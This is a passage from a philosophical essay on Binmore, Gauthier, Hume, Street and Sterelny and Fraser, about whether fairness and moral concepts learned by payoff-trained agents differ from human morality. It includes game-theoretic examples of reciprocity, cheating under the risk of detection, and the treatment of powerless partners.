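| 6 | 28 (24) | 26 (24) | 576 |
| 7 | 34 (30) | 22 (20) | 600 |
| 8 | 40 (36) | 18 (16) | 576 |

With equal weights, fairness selects place 6, where both gain 24. Hard bargaining leads to place 7, where they gain 30 and 20. If the weights drift as Binmore predicts, they will settle at 3:2, because 30/3 equals 20/2, and both players will then regard place 7 as fair. An outsider who saw them meet there couldn't tell whether they had followed a norm or bargained. But the norm would still be useful if circumstances changed, because they could apply the familiar weights without bargaining again.

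Binmore accepts the consequence, describing fairness as a way of balancing power and denying that it was ever a substitute for power. The economist Paul Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, suggests that the self-policing requirement could also explain why so many societies between the foragers and modern times were so unequal. Many of them depended on slaves, who couldn't walk away from the social contract.

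Binmore is less clear about who gets the larger weight. In one place he remarks that a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner had better not take a generous helping, but in another he predicts that people everywhere will think it fair for someone of high status to get the smaller share.

### Against Gauthier

Binmore thinks Gauthier was mistaken to write that "were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous". Even if duty is only enlightened interest, he argues, people still need shared rules for choosing which equilibrium to play.

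Binmore also thinks there is nothing to solve in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Economists assign payoffs by asking what a player would choose. Writing 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating means that the player would defect if she knew her partner had cooperated. The payoffs against a defector mean that she would defect in that case too. Claiming that she would rationally cooperate therefore contradicts the description of the game. Binmore concedes that this is a tautology but doesn't see why that should count against it. He adds that humans would never have become social animals if the game of life were a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

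This argument is less damaging to Gauthier than Binmore suggests. Gauthier asked which disposition it is rational to have. On MacIntosh's reading, someone who acquires a preference for cooperating with like-minded partners has changed her payoffs and is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma when she meets one. Binmore's definition doesn't exclude such people, so he needs a factual argument that they would be rare or would not last.

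Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, makes two arguments against the view that people have an inner mechanism that commits them to cooperating. First, he accuses Gauthier and others of the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", the belief that people can reliably read one another's intentions, and points out that newspapers are full of successful deceit. Second, he asks why evolution would preserve such a mechanism, and why, if people have one, nearly all laboratory subjects end up defecting after about ten one-shot games played for money. The second argument is better. Gauthier assumed only that dispositions are translucent, or partly readable, so stories of successful deceit don't refute him. The charge of fallacy doesn't apply at all to Danielson's programs, which could read one another's strategies.

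### What this implies for payoff-trained agents

Binmore wasn't writing about machine learning, but he does respond to people who object that a theory like his reduces humans to apes or robots. He replies that if we are apes or robots, then human society is one way a society of apes or robots can operate, and nothing we value about it disappears.

On Binmore's account, the reciprocity that a payoff-trained agent learns is the same sort of thing as human fairness. He denies that human fairness has an authority that would bind us even if no one could punish us, though most people would say it does. When critics ask by what authority he recommends any reform, he answers that he has "no source of moral authority at all" and that everyone else is in the same position. He removes the contrast between strategy and morality by denying that morality has this higher authority, not by giving it to strategy.

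Binmore thinks that people mostly don't reflect on what they are doing, and that they usually apply their sense of fairness as unconsciously as they tie their shoelaces. So the agents' lack of reflection also isn't a valid objection.

However, many reciprocating agents would not have a fairness norm in Binmore's sense. Reciprocity sustains an equilibrium once the players are in it, while fairness selects which equilibrium they play. Two agents that have learned tit-for-tat can keep each other cooperating without having any general way to divide gains. To have a fairness norm, they would need a rule they could apply to new games, and weights for comparing one agent's gains with another's. An agent that had learned to expect half of every surplus in one game might have only a habit suited to that game.

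### Whether self-regarding agents would need fairness

Seabright accepts that morality evolved but doubts that it would have evolved in creatures who cared only about themselves and their kin, whom he calls purely self-regarding. If foragers watched one another closely enough for the threat of punishment to keep everyone honest, they could also have bargained over which equilibrium to play. Someone who bargained for herself would then have done better than someone who imagined being another person. But if they couldn't watch one another closely, determined cheats would have ruined most forms of cooperation. A forager who found honey while alone in the forest could easily have eaten some and hidden the rest.

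Binmore agrees that bargaining would serve as well as fairness where people can bargain. But he replies that fairness evolved before language made bargaining possible, and that people now use fairness mainly where negotiating is impossible or isn't worth the trouble. This is a good answer to the first half of the dilemma. Seabright had supposed that foragers could agree on their rules by meeting occasionally, but without language they couldn't have discussed terms when they met. The reply doesn't address the case of the hidden honey.

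Seabright's own solution is that people evolved a real, if modest, liking for returning kindness and punishing cheats, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. A few such people can make a large difference, because selfish people will imitate them to gain a good reputation. He thinks ideas of justice could have grown out of this liking once people began to reflect on it. For example, a woman who wants to repay a man for helping her when she was hungry has to work out when he is hungry, which requires her to see things from his side.

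One could test this disagreement in artificial agents. If Binmore is right, payoff-trained agents that can't exchange offers should have more use for a general concept of a fair share than those that can negotiate every division.

### Stability and the evidence from experiments

In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), the economist Herbert Gintis objects to the foundation of the theory, arguing that the equilibria of the folk theorem lack dynamic stability when a game has several players. A group that slips slightly out of such an equilibrium need not return to it. One reason, Seabright reports, is that cooperation can collapse if retaliation is even slightly unreliable. The danger grows with the size of the group. If each of ten cooperating members has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a cheat in a given round, the group will wrongly suspect someone in about 40 per cent of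 rounds.

Binmore answers that Gintis demands too much, since no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could pass his test. He and Larry Samuelson expect populations to drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. He adds that monitoring is hardly a burden in a small community, where neighbours enjoy keeping an eye on one another. The point about monitoring is more convincing for a village than for a large population. Binmore himself cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who found that the Orma, an African people, ran successful village collections for projects such as schools, while regional and national collections were corrupt.

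Gintis thinks groups are held together by strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate with cooperators and punish cheats at a personal loss, even with no prospect of repayment. In *Behavioral Ethics*, Gintis (2009) describes an experiment by Kiyonari and colleagues in which 149 Japanese students played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for money. When the players moved simultaneously, 38 per cent cooperated. Among those who learned that their partner had already cooperated, 62 per cent did, although it cost them about five dollars. Gauthier's constrained maximizer would also cooperate in that situation, while a straightforward maximizer would defect.

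Binmore doesn't dispute that beginners behave like this. He thinks they bring habits from everyday life, where games repeat, and lose them as they learn that the experimental game doesn't repeat. He cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a common fund, in which about 90 per cent of subjects ended up giving nothing. He also re-examines an experiment that Gintis relies on, in which workers could repay a generous wage with extra effort. Workers had that chance in 26 final rounds, and in 16 of them they made the least effort possible.

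Binmore also shows that a few reciprocators can lead selfish players to behave generously. In his model of a small labour market, each player has a one-in-eight chance of being someone who always reciprocates until anyone fails to do so. The others are selfish, yet the model has an equilibrium in which everyone behaves generously until the final period. His view is close to Seabright's, except that he attributes the reciprocators' behaviour to heavy social conditioning and not to their genes. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) call Binmore and his colleague Avner Shaked's interpretation of the experimental evidence untenable.

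Whether Gintis is right matters for payoff-trained agents. If he is, many people reciprocate partly for its own sake, and an agent that reciprocated only while doing so raised its payoff would not be doing the same sort of thing. The difference would lie in their motives. Gintis thinks people cooperate because it pleases them and punish cheats out of anger, but he doesn't claim that they act from a sense of duty.

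### Whether anything is special about fairness

Hédoin (2018) argues in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism* that Binmore leaves his theory open to moral scepticism by making the original position a product of evolution. Rawls could say that the original position expressed a Kantian ideal, but for Binmore it is a tool that evolution happened to give us. A sceptic can therefore accept Binmore's whole history of fairness, including that people use the original position, and still deny that its results give her any reason to act.

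Binmore could reply that fairness is a convention, and that asking whether it is really binding is like asking whether the left is really the correct side of the road. Hédoin thinks this leads to a purely behaviourist view of morality, in which fairness norms are no different from any other regularity in behaviour.

The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, agrees with most of this view. At a crossroads he gives way to whoever arrived first because he expects other drivers to do the same, and he resents those who don't. He needs no imagined bargain to explain either the rule or the resentment. Binmore replied that the original position does capture something distinctive about fairness. He can therefore answer half of Hédoin's complaint, because a fairness norm, unlike a rule of the road, divides gains by comparing what different people would get. But Binmore offers the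 sceptic no reason to comply beyond her own interest, since he thinks no one can give her one.

Hédoin prefers versions of conventionalism that emphasise the reasons that establish a moral convention. On such a view, if two agents divided every surplus the same way but only one had the right kind of reason for it, only that one would be following a moral convention.

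## The case that cooperation for advantage is not morality

If two agents can divide every surplus in the same way while only one of them follows a moral convention, the difference must lie in their reasons. Many philosophers go further than Hédoin and hold that cooperating for advantage is never moral, however fair the result. They object that someone who cooperates for advantage has the wrong motive, has no reason to continue when he can safely cheat, and needs to treat well only those who can help or harm him. People often treat these objections as one, but a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

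### The shopkeeper's motive

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who deals honestly because honesty brings in customers. The philosopher Velleman contrasts him with one who would rather shortchange people and refrains solely because morality forbids it. Both give correct change, but Kant holds that only the second man's honesty has moral worth. The first does what duty requires, but for the sake of trade, so he would have no motive to be honest with a traveller who will never come back and has nobody to tell.

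The example is about what motivates the first shopkeeper, and it doesn't show that he acts wrongly. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, points out that a man who pays his bills because he is afraid of the county court has still done what he ought to do, though not in the way he ought to. The example also doesn't show that the shopkeeper lacks moral concepts, since he may be quick to spot dishonesty in other shopkeepers.

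Prichard objects to justifying duty by its advantages. People who find their duties irksome start to wonder whether they really have them, and ask for a proof. Philosophers from Plato to Mill have tried to supply one by showing that doing one's duty makes one happier. Prichard thinks this answers the wrong question, because showing that we will be happier if we keep our engagements "only makes us want to keep them". Suppose a woman doubts whether she has to keep a promise that has become burdensome, and a friend convinces her that keeping it will benefit her in the long run. She is now willing to keep it, just as she would be willing to take a medicine once she knew it would cure her. But her friend hasn't told her whether she is obliged to keep it, which is what she asked.

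Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, distinguishes two responses to someone who grants that some moral claims are true but asks what difference they make to him. Gauthier accepts the demand that morality answer to each person's reason and tries to meet it. Prichard rejects the demand as illegitimate because he thinks people can only apprehend an obligation directly and can never prove it.

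One of Prichard's examples of a directly apprehended obligation is reciprocity. When someone has done us a service, we see that we ought to do him one in return, as immediately as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may first need some non-moral thinking, for instance to recall that this is the person who helped. A payoff-trained agent may do that part well, since it has to keep track of who helped and who cheated. On Prichard's view, it would still not see that the past service obliges it. He gives no way of checking from outside whether anyone sees this, so his positive view is of little use for deciding about a machine, but his criticism of advantage doesn't depend on that view.

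Gauthier can avoid part of the criticism. His constrained maximizer keeps a fair agreement even when she knows breaking it would benefit her more, so she then resembles Kant's second shopkeeper more than his first. But Prichard could still ask why she ought to have this disposition, and Gauthier's answer is that having it is to her advantage.

The argument from motive applies to fewer artificial agents than it seems to, because an agent shaped by payoff need not aim at payoff. Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. The kind that forecasts its own returns before each move is in the first shopkeeper's position, but the network-only kind may not be. Reward shapes people too, and if a history of reward kept a motive from being moral, hardly anyone would have moral motives. Parents praise children for telling the truth and punish them for lying, yet a woman who learned honesty this way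 can now be honest when nobody is watching.

A Kantian might answer that the network would stop being honest if someone retrained it on games where honesty loses, which suggests that it was honest for the payoff all along. But people also become dishonest in corrupt offices. A motive that new incentives can destroy is fragile, but it need not have been a desire for those incentives. The argument therefore rules out moral motives only in agents that aim at their own payoff. It leaves the other agents undecided, since they may be acting from habit.

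### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a man on an otherwise empty night bus takes a sleeping passenger's wallet and nobody ever finds out. On Gauthier's account, any mistake he made concerns his own prospects, because he acted on a disposition that would shut him out of good arrangements if other people could see it. The passenger is relevant only because he needs the cooperation of people like her, who would never agree to terms that let others rob them in their sleep.

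Most of us would say that he wronged her. If he feels guilty, he feels guilty about what she lost. Anyone who hears of it will be angry with him, as they wouldn't be with a man who had forgotten to insure his house. Nicholas Southwood makes this sort of objection in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010). He argues that theories built on self-interest don't account for how moral experience is directed at other people.

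Philosophers say that advantage is the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers to pay a woman to believe that a bridge is safe, the offer gives her a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the benefits of honesty give people a reason to want to be honest, but they have no bearing on whether theft wrongs its victim.

This objection is about the content of a concept as well as motives, whereas the shopkeeper example is only about motives. A category that meant only "act that will lose me partners" would not be a concept of wrongness, even if it picked out exactly the wrong acts in every case the agent had met. A payoff-trained agent may have a richer concept, because it may need to represent what a partner wants and what she has lost in order to predict what she will do.

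Anyone who presses the objection against Gauthier needs a better answer to the thief than Gauthier's. Gauthier assumes that a person's reasons all depend on what he cares about. A critic who shares this assumption can say that morality consists in caring about people like the passenger, but that gives the thief no reason to leave her wallet alone, because he doesn't care about her. Gauthier at least tries to give him one. To do better, the critic has to claim that the thief has a reason whether he cares or not, and defending such reasons is a large task.

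Gauthier's view here is also closer to ordinary life than his critics tend to admit. Much of everyday morality concerns reputation and returned favours, and people often experience it as a burden they would rather avoid. His view also allows people to care about others. He expects those who share in fair and profitable arrangements to grow fond of one another, especially in activities that nobody can do alone, such as playing in an orchestra.

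Something similar might happen in an artificial agent. An agent that constantly works out what its partners want, to predict them, might save effort by giving their wants some weight directly, and training on payoff could favour this shortcut. But concern that arose this way might well extend only to partners the agent benefited from understanding.

### The sensible knave

In the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume asks whether someone who considered only his own happiness would do best to practise every virtue. He thinks this is true of kindness and generosity, which are pleasant to exercise and make a person welcome, but that justice may be an exception. He imagines a "sensible knave" who sees that society needs rules of property and that honesty is usually the best policy, and who therefore "observes the general rule, and takes advantage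 of all the exceptions".

The knave raises a problem about authority. People ordinarily think that a moral requirement applies to someone whether or not it suits them. But a requirement that rests on advantage alone should lapse wherever breaking it is safe and profitable. Plato's character Glaucon had posed an even harder challenge, which Davis (2017) recounts in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*. Glaucon compared an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and asked Socrates to show that justice is still worth having.

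Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied the knave. He says an honest man feels too much antipathy to treachery for any profit to outweigh it, and needs peace of mind to be happy. He adds that even a successful knave has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This may well be true of honest people, but the knave doesn't have these feelings, so by his own reckoning he has lost nothing. Davis rejects replies of this type as circular, since they count being just among a person's interests and then recommend justice because it serves those interests. The reply also doesn't apply to an agent whose reward includes nothing like peace of mind.

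Hume also says that knaves get caught. They mean to cheat rarely and in secret, but sooner or later they give in to some temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. The payoffs used earlier make it possible to work out how far this threat goes. Let d be the chance that a partner discovers a particular act of cheating, and suppose that a partner who discovers one never cooperates again. Cheating gains 2 now. Discovery costs 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ). So a single act of cheating pays when

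d < (1 − δ)/δ

At a discount factor of 0.9, a cheater who is discovered loses 18, and cheating is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below one in nine. At 0.99, the chance has to be below about one in a hundred. So among people who expect to deal with one another for a long time, the risk of exposure makes cheating foolish on most occasions but not all, and the knave cheats only when the risk is low.

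Someone who cheats only when it looks safe might misjudge the risk. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and half of the chances that look safe carry a 1 per cent risk of discovery while the other half carry a 30 per cent risk. Someone who can't tell them apart faces an average risk of 15.5 per cent and loses about 0.8, on average, each time he cheats. He would do better to be honest every time, and Sterelny and Fraser also see value in fixed commitment. But someone who can tell them apart, and cheats only on the 1 per cent chances, gains about 1.8 each time, on average.

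The risk of being caught gives a self-interested agent a reason to be honest. Gauthier's constrained maximizer has a further reason, because her disposition is translucent, meaning that others can often detect it and decide whether to cooperate with her. Both reasons weaken as an agent gets better at judging risks and hiding its dispositions. A skilled liar has reason to be honest only with people sharp enough to see through him. This gives people who are easy to fool less protection, yet few of us would accept that they are owed less honesty.

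Gauthier also takes the terms of cooperation from a rational bargain that, as Mintoff notes, assumes perfect information, and nobody has ever taken part in such a bargain. An actual promise may give someone a reason to act, but there are too many merely possible agreements for each of them to give one. A woman who would have rented her spare room to a stranger for a thousand pounds a night need not take in a stranger tonight, when no one has offered her anything. Gauthier later answered that a society comes as close as it can to being a voluntary association by keeping to terms people would have agreed on. That ideal is attractive, but a thoroughgoing egoist need not share it.

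The risk of detection and the value of a fixed disposition explain much of everyday honesty. They don't cover cases where an agent knows that cheating is safe and that nobody can read its disposition, which are the cases the knave waits for. It is less clear what this gap proves. Prichard can't offer the knave a proof that he should be just either, since Prichard thinks there are none, and Binmore would say that no rule has the kind of authority the knave escapes. The gap refutes the claim that self-interest always gives everyone a reason to be just, but it doesn't show that the knave lacks moral concepts. He has to know the rule to exploit its exceptions, so his case, like the shopkeeper's, is about reasons and motives.

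### The powerless partner

Detection deters an agent only if someone can act on what they detect. Suppose the agent's partner can neither reward nor punish it. In each round, the agent alone decides whether to take 3 and leave 3 for the partner, or take 5 and leave nothing. With a discount factor of δ, taking 5 every time is worth 5/(1 − δ) and taking 3 every time is worth 3/(1 − δ), so taking 5 is better whatever the value of δ.

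With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the agent gets 50 by exploiting the powerless partner and 30 by cooperating. Against a partner that retaliates permanently, it would get 14 by always defecting and 30 by cooperating. Patience makes cooperation worthwhile with the partner who retaliates, but with the powerless partner it only makes exploitation more valuable, because the extra 2 a round adds up to 2/(1 − δ).

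Gauthier's constrained maximizer would take the 5 too, because she can get it without cooperation and sharing would leave her with 3. The proviso against worsening other people's positions does not protect a powerless partner, who has no cooperation to withhold from someone who ignores the proviso.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. He isn't recommending cruelty to them, but on his theory they have no claim of their own, so their protection depends on whether someone with bargaining power cares about them.

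Hume held that justice applies only among beings who can make one another feel their resentment, though he thought humaneness would still require gentle treatment of the rest. Brian Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), thinks Hume's account explains very well when people actually restrain themselves. It explains why victors enslaved and killed the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other animals. But a theory of justice should be able to condemn these things, so Barry separates a rational contract for mutual advantage from principles that can withstand impartial appraisal. He cites Peter Singer's argument that a being's interests can count even if it can't act morally itself, as people already accept for young children.

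Bargaining power also seems to be the wrong basis for moral standing. In Gauthier's scheme, a machine that felt nothing would have standing if it had enough to trade, while an animal in pain would have none.

Some philosophers have tried to include the powerless in the contract. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, argues that contractors can agree to norms that give some animals moral standing. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, adds that many animals can have enough standing to require decent treatment, although a contract may give some beings more standing than others.

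The powerless could be protected if some contractors care about them and refuse to cooperate with anyone who mistreats them. Whether this works depends on how many such protectors there are and how much they have to offer. At a discount factor of 0.9, exploiting a powerless partner gains 20 over the whole game. If one protector, playing for the usual payoffs, responds by never cooperating with the exploiter again, the exploiter loses at most 18 and still gains overall, so it would take two protectors to deter exploitation.

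Barry makes a practical version of this point against the contract theorist David Richards. Richards's contractors don't include animals, but they do know that people generally sympathise with animals. Barry replies that such sympathy varies with time and place and goes mainly to pets, while most of the suffering modern societies inflict on animals is incidental to making money or publishing research.

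Self-interested contractors might also agree to protect the powerless as a form of insurance, since anyone may become disabled. But an adult who bargains for herself knows that she wasn't born with a severe disability and will never be an animal, so she has no need to insure against either. A veil of ignorance that hid even the parties' species from them would protect animals and people born with severe disabilities too, and Barry sees no objection in principle to such a veil. But the veil works by hiding from powerful people that they are powerful. Someone who knows she is powerful needs a reason other than advantage to set that knowledge aside. Binmore's contract can't supply that reason, because it has to hold up after everyone has found out who they are.

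Norcross thinks that the well-known versions of social contract theory all beg the question against animals and fail to answer the argument from marginal cases, which is that any ability cited to exclude animals is also missing in some humans. He seems right about contracts based on advantage. Whose interests count depends largely on who takes part in the bargain. If participants are chosen on the basis of advantage, the powerless are excluded, so including them requires some other basis. T. M. Scanlon, whose contract theory doesn't start from self-interest, treats the contract as an account of only one part of morality. Gauthier can't do the same, because he wants to derive morality from self-interest alone and so has no other part to appeal to.

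An agent trained on payoffs may also learn a concept of "fair share" that doesn't cover powerless partners. Such an agent earns more reward if it can distinguish partners who can respond from partners who can't, and its concept may apply only to the first group. Leaving a powerless partner with nothing would then not count as unfair. This concept would differ in content from the human one, since most people regard the helpless as among the clearest victims of unfairness.

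The category might still extend to powerless partners if the agent couldn't tell who they were. Suppose a share s of its partners retaliate permanently and the rest can't respond. Cooperating with all of them is at least as good as defecting against all of them when s × δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, at least about 56 per cent of partners must be able to retaliate. The powerless would then benefit from the agent's ignorance, and further training could end this once the agent found a reliable way to identify them.

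Hume distinguishes the language of self-love from the language of morals by its content. Someone who calls another man his enemy or his rival is describing how that man stands to him. When he calls the man vicious, he takes up a point of view that he expects all his hearers to share. Hume excludes self-love from the origin of morals on these grounds, and says explicitly that he does so because of its direction, not because it is too weak. "Partner who cheated" could be either kind of term. If it means "one who cheated me", it belongs with "enemy". An agent that used it as a moral term would also apply it to those who cheat strangers or people too weak to object, and to itself when it cheats.

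## Whether facts about cooperation are moral facts

Even if an agent used "partner who cheated" as a moral term in Hume's sense, the term might not pick out a moral fact. The same doubt arises about people's moral terms. If our ancestors condemned cheats because doing so helped them cooperate and leave more descendants, we can explain the condemnation without supposing that cheating is really wrong. Debunkers think this history undermines moral belief, while some naturalists think it shows what the moral facts are.

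### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realists who hold that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, don't depend on our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements. A realist can grant that Hitler was depraved partly because of what he valued, but thinks that, given those values, he was depraved no matter what anyone thinks about it, now or after reflection.

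Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took a favour as a reason to return it would tend to do better than one that took it as a reason to attack whoever did the favour. People in many cultures make the first kind of judgement, and hardly anyone makes the second. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed or fed them. Street thinks selection acted on wordless tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, and that these tendencies influenced the judgements people later learned to put into words. She doesn't think anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to return favours". Male lions kill cubs that aren't their own, and she expects that if we had evolved to live as lions do, our considered views about infanticide would be different.

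A realist has to say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would reach the truth only by luck. The realist may answer that centuries of careful reflection have corrected our values. Street replies that we reflect by testing some value judgements against others, so if selection has distorted all of them, it has also distorted the ones we use as tests.

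Street compares two scientific hypotheses about how selection shaped our value judgements. On the tracking account, selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths about value. On the adaptive link account, value judgements helped our ancestors because they linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. Someone who judges that she ought to return a favour will usually return it, and people will go on helping her. This second explanation works equally well whether her judgement is true or false.

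Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account, because it needs no independent truths about value. She also argues that it is clearer. A creature that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but it is hard to see what would happen to a creature that failed to notice a moral truth of the non-naturalist's kind. Finally, she argues that it explains more. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if members were more likely to be relatives or to return help. A defender of the tracking account would have to say that people came to favor their own group because outsiders really do deserve worse treatment, which many people no longer believe.

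Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

Street thinks we should give up realism rather than conclude that we know nothing about value, which she finds far-fetched. If truths about value depend in some way on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that attitudes produced by selection fit them.

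### Joyce on the moral sense

Richard Joyce's argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) tries to explain why people make moral judgements at all, whatever their content. People often benefit from cooperating in the long run, but they are bad at waiting, and cheating benefits them now. A forager may know that sharing her meat today will bring her a share of someone else's next week, and still want to eat it all tonight. Joyce suggests that natural selection offset this weakness by giving people a sense that some acts are required of them, backed by emotions such as guilt. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, quote his description of morality as a "motivational bulwark" against temptation.

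If Joyce is right, the forager's belief that she is required to share would have been just as useful in a world where nobody is required to do anything. He infers that moral beliefs lack justification, but not that they are false, since a belief can be true even if people came to hold it because it was useful.

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, gives an example to show that arguments of this type can work. The inhabitants of an imaginary planet feel strongly obliged to stay out of certain regions, and their philosophers debate the basis of the obligation. Visiting scientists discover that these regions once held radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead. The radiation altered the genes of those who entered, so selection favoured an inborn aversion to the regions. Once the inhabitants learn this, they no longer seem justified in believing that the regions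 are forbidden.

Human eyesight also evolved, but learning its history gives us no such reason to distrust it, because our ancestors benefited from seeing accurately where food and predators were. Koon points out that all selection favours fitter organisms, so one has to ask how a faculty made its owners fitter. Eyesight did so by giving them accurate beliefs, whereas Koon thinks the moral sense did so by promoting cooperation. We also have no independent faculty with which to check the moral sense's results.

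The naturalist may have a reply. Koon stipulates that the radiation would not have harmed the inhabitants' children, so the inhabitants never had an ordinary reason to stay away. If it had harmed the children, and the thorium were still there, the discovery would have shown that the inhabitants were right to keep out, even if they had misunderstood why. The history of a belief can support or undermine it, depending on what people were responding to when they formed it.

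### The argument with training in place of selection

Payoff training shapes an agent's concepts as selection is supposed to have shaped ours, so one can restate Street's argument in terms of artificial agents. Suppose an agent has learned a category, "fair share", that matches an independent moral truth. If reward is unrelated to such truths, the match is luck. Someone might claim that training led the agent to the truth, but it is simpler to say that the agent learned the category because it helped the agent choose moves that earned reward. The Q-learning rule described earlier uses the reward, the discount factor and the agent's own estimates. A moral truth could affect what the agent learned only by affecting one of these.

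The case of the powerless partner showed that a patient agent earns more by cooperating with partners that retaliate and exploiting those that can't. Suppose the partners that retaliate are blue and those that can't are green. Training will then favour cooperating with blue partners and exploiting green ones. Self-interest explains both behaviours, just as Street's adaptive link account explains both loyalty to one's group and hostility to outsiders. Anyone who says that the agent has discovered a moral truth about how to treat blue partners has to explain why the same training led it to exploit green ones.

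In one respect, the argument is stronger for agents than for people. Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, but researchers can record every reward an agent receives. They can also retrain the agent with different payoffs and check whether its concept of cooperation changes.

Street's debunking argument fits these agents poorly in other respects. Debunking arguments remove the justification for beliefs, and an agent may have no moral beliefs to debunk. Its category "partner who cheated" may just be a record of who defected. Knowing how the agent learned this category should then increase our confidence in it, because an agent that misidentified cheats would have earned less. The argument would apply only if the agent also judged that cheating was wrong. It also concerns what reflective creatures should conclude once they learn what has influenced their values, and an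 agent that can't represent its own training can't draw such a conclusion.

Artificial agents also have designers. A research team might choose partners that punish unequal offers because the team thinks unequal offers are unfair. If the team's opinion was connected to moral truth, the agent's concept would be too. But a debunker can ask where the team got its opinion, so the same problem arises for human beings.

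If agents trained only on payoff came to divide gains fairly, Street could say that the adaptive link account does not need to appeal to moral truths. A naturalist could accept the result too, because on her view the payoffs depend on moral facts.

### Sterelny and Fraser's answer

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) point out that some sets of norms produce larger gains from cooperation than others, and that people will keep up a set of norms only if the gains reach enough of them. They identify moral truths with the maxims that belong to the best or nearly best of these sets.

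Suppose ten families fish the same lake. If each fishes alone, it catches 4 units of fish a day. They could do better by coordinating, and two arrangements are under discussion:

| Arrangement | Three strongest families | Other seven families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each family fishes alone | 4 each | 4 each | 40 |
| The strongest keep the best spots | 28 each | 2 each | 98 |
| Families take turns at the best spots | 9 each | 9 each | 90 |

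Letting the strongest families keep the best spots produces the largest total, but it won't last, because the other seven would each do better alone. Taking turns produces nearly as much and gives every family a reason to continue. So "take your turn" belongs to a near-optimal set of norms, and this would be true even if every family on the lake believed that the strong deserve the best spots. Sterelny and Fraser call themselves realists because they think moral facts depend on what people are like and how they live, but aren't made true by people's opinions.

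They don't expect every group to have the same best norms, or to have only one best set. Which norms are best depends on the group's size, its way of life and the differences among its members. They also don't think each norm corresponds to a separate fact about cooperation, since a norm usually guides many choices and works together with other norms.

This gives Sterelny and Fraser a reply to Street's charge that no one can explain how grasping moral truths would have helped our ancestors. They can say it helped because those truths were about which ways of behaving make cooperation succeed. They describe two pressures. First, people choose their partners, so a good reputation is valuable, and often the most reliable way to get one is to deserve it. Second, as social life became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about work and property case by case. They came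 to rely on standard expectations and to resent anyone who broke them, and these expectations became norms.

A debunker may still say that people's moral opinions explain their behaviour and that moral facts explain nothing further. Sterelny and Fraser answer that some norms have spread because they were true, and describe three ways this can happen. When someone is generous to a friend and sees that she is pleased, he is pleased too and becomes more likely to be generous again. People can see whether neighbours with different norms help one another or feud. Groups whose norms kept the peace did better than their rivals, so those norms became more common.

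Sterelny and Fraser's main example is cruelty. They say that crowds stopped watching public executions for entertainment partly because people accepted a norm against cruelty, and that people accepted the norm because it is true. They conjecture that we would feel differently about cruelty if human psychology had been different and cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishments. We should expect this kind of dependence if moral opinion tracks facts about cooperation. But they give no historical evidence that the norm spread because of its effects on cooperation, and sympathy for the victims might explain the change just as well.

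The philosopher Philip Kitcher raises another difficulty. A physicist who recognises a particle track in a photograph can say why her judgement is reliable, but people who judge that an act is wrong usually can't. Sterelny and Fraser compare such people to early biologists, who classified species fairly reliably before the theory of evolution explained why their methods worked.

They also argue that true moral beliefs are a "fuel for success" because they help people carry out many different plans. Someone who can tell which norms really support cooperation is better at choosing partners. She can also improve the small groups she belongs to, such as her family or workplace, for instance by standing up to a colleague who leaves his work to others. But true moral beliefs don't always benefit the person who holds them. In a community that forbids men and women to talk to each other, a man who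 ignores the rule will seem strange or wicked to his neighbours, so he has an incentive to believe in the rule as well as to follow it.

### Ballistic commitment

Sterelny and Fraser agree with Gauthier that morality is a form of prudence, because being moral is in most people's interest most of the time. But they don't think it is only prudence. They call our commitment to moral norms "ballistic", a word they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Just as someone who throws a ball can't steer it afterwards, someone with a ballistic commitment doesn't reconsider it whenever she could profit from an exception. On the night bus described earlier, such a person may see that nobody would catch her taking the wallet and still feel that she mustn't.

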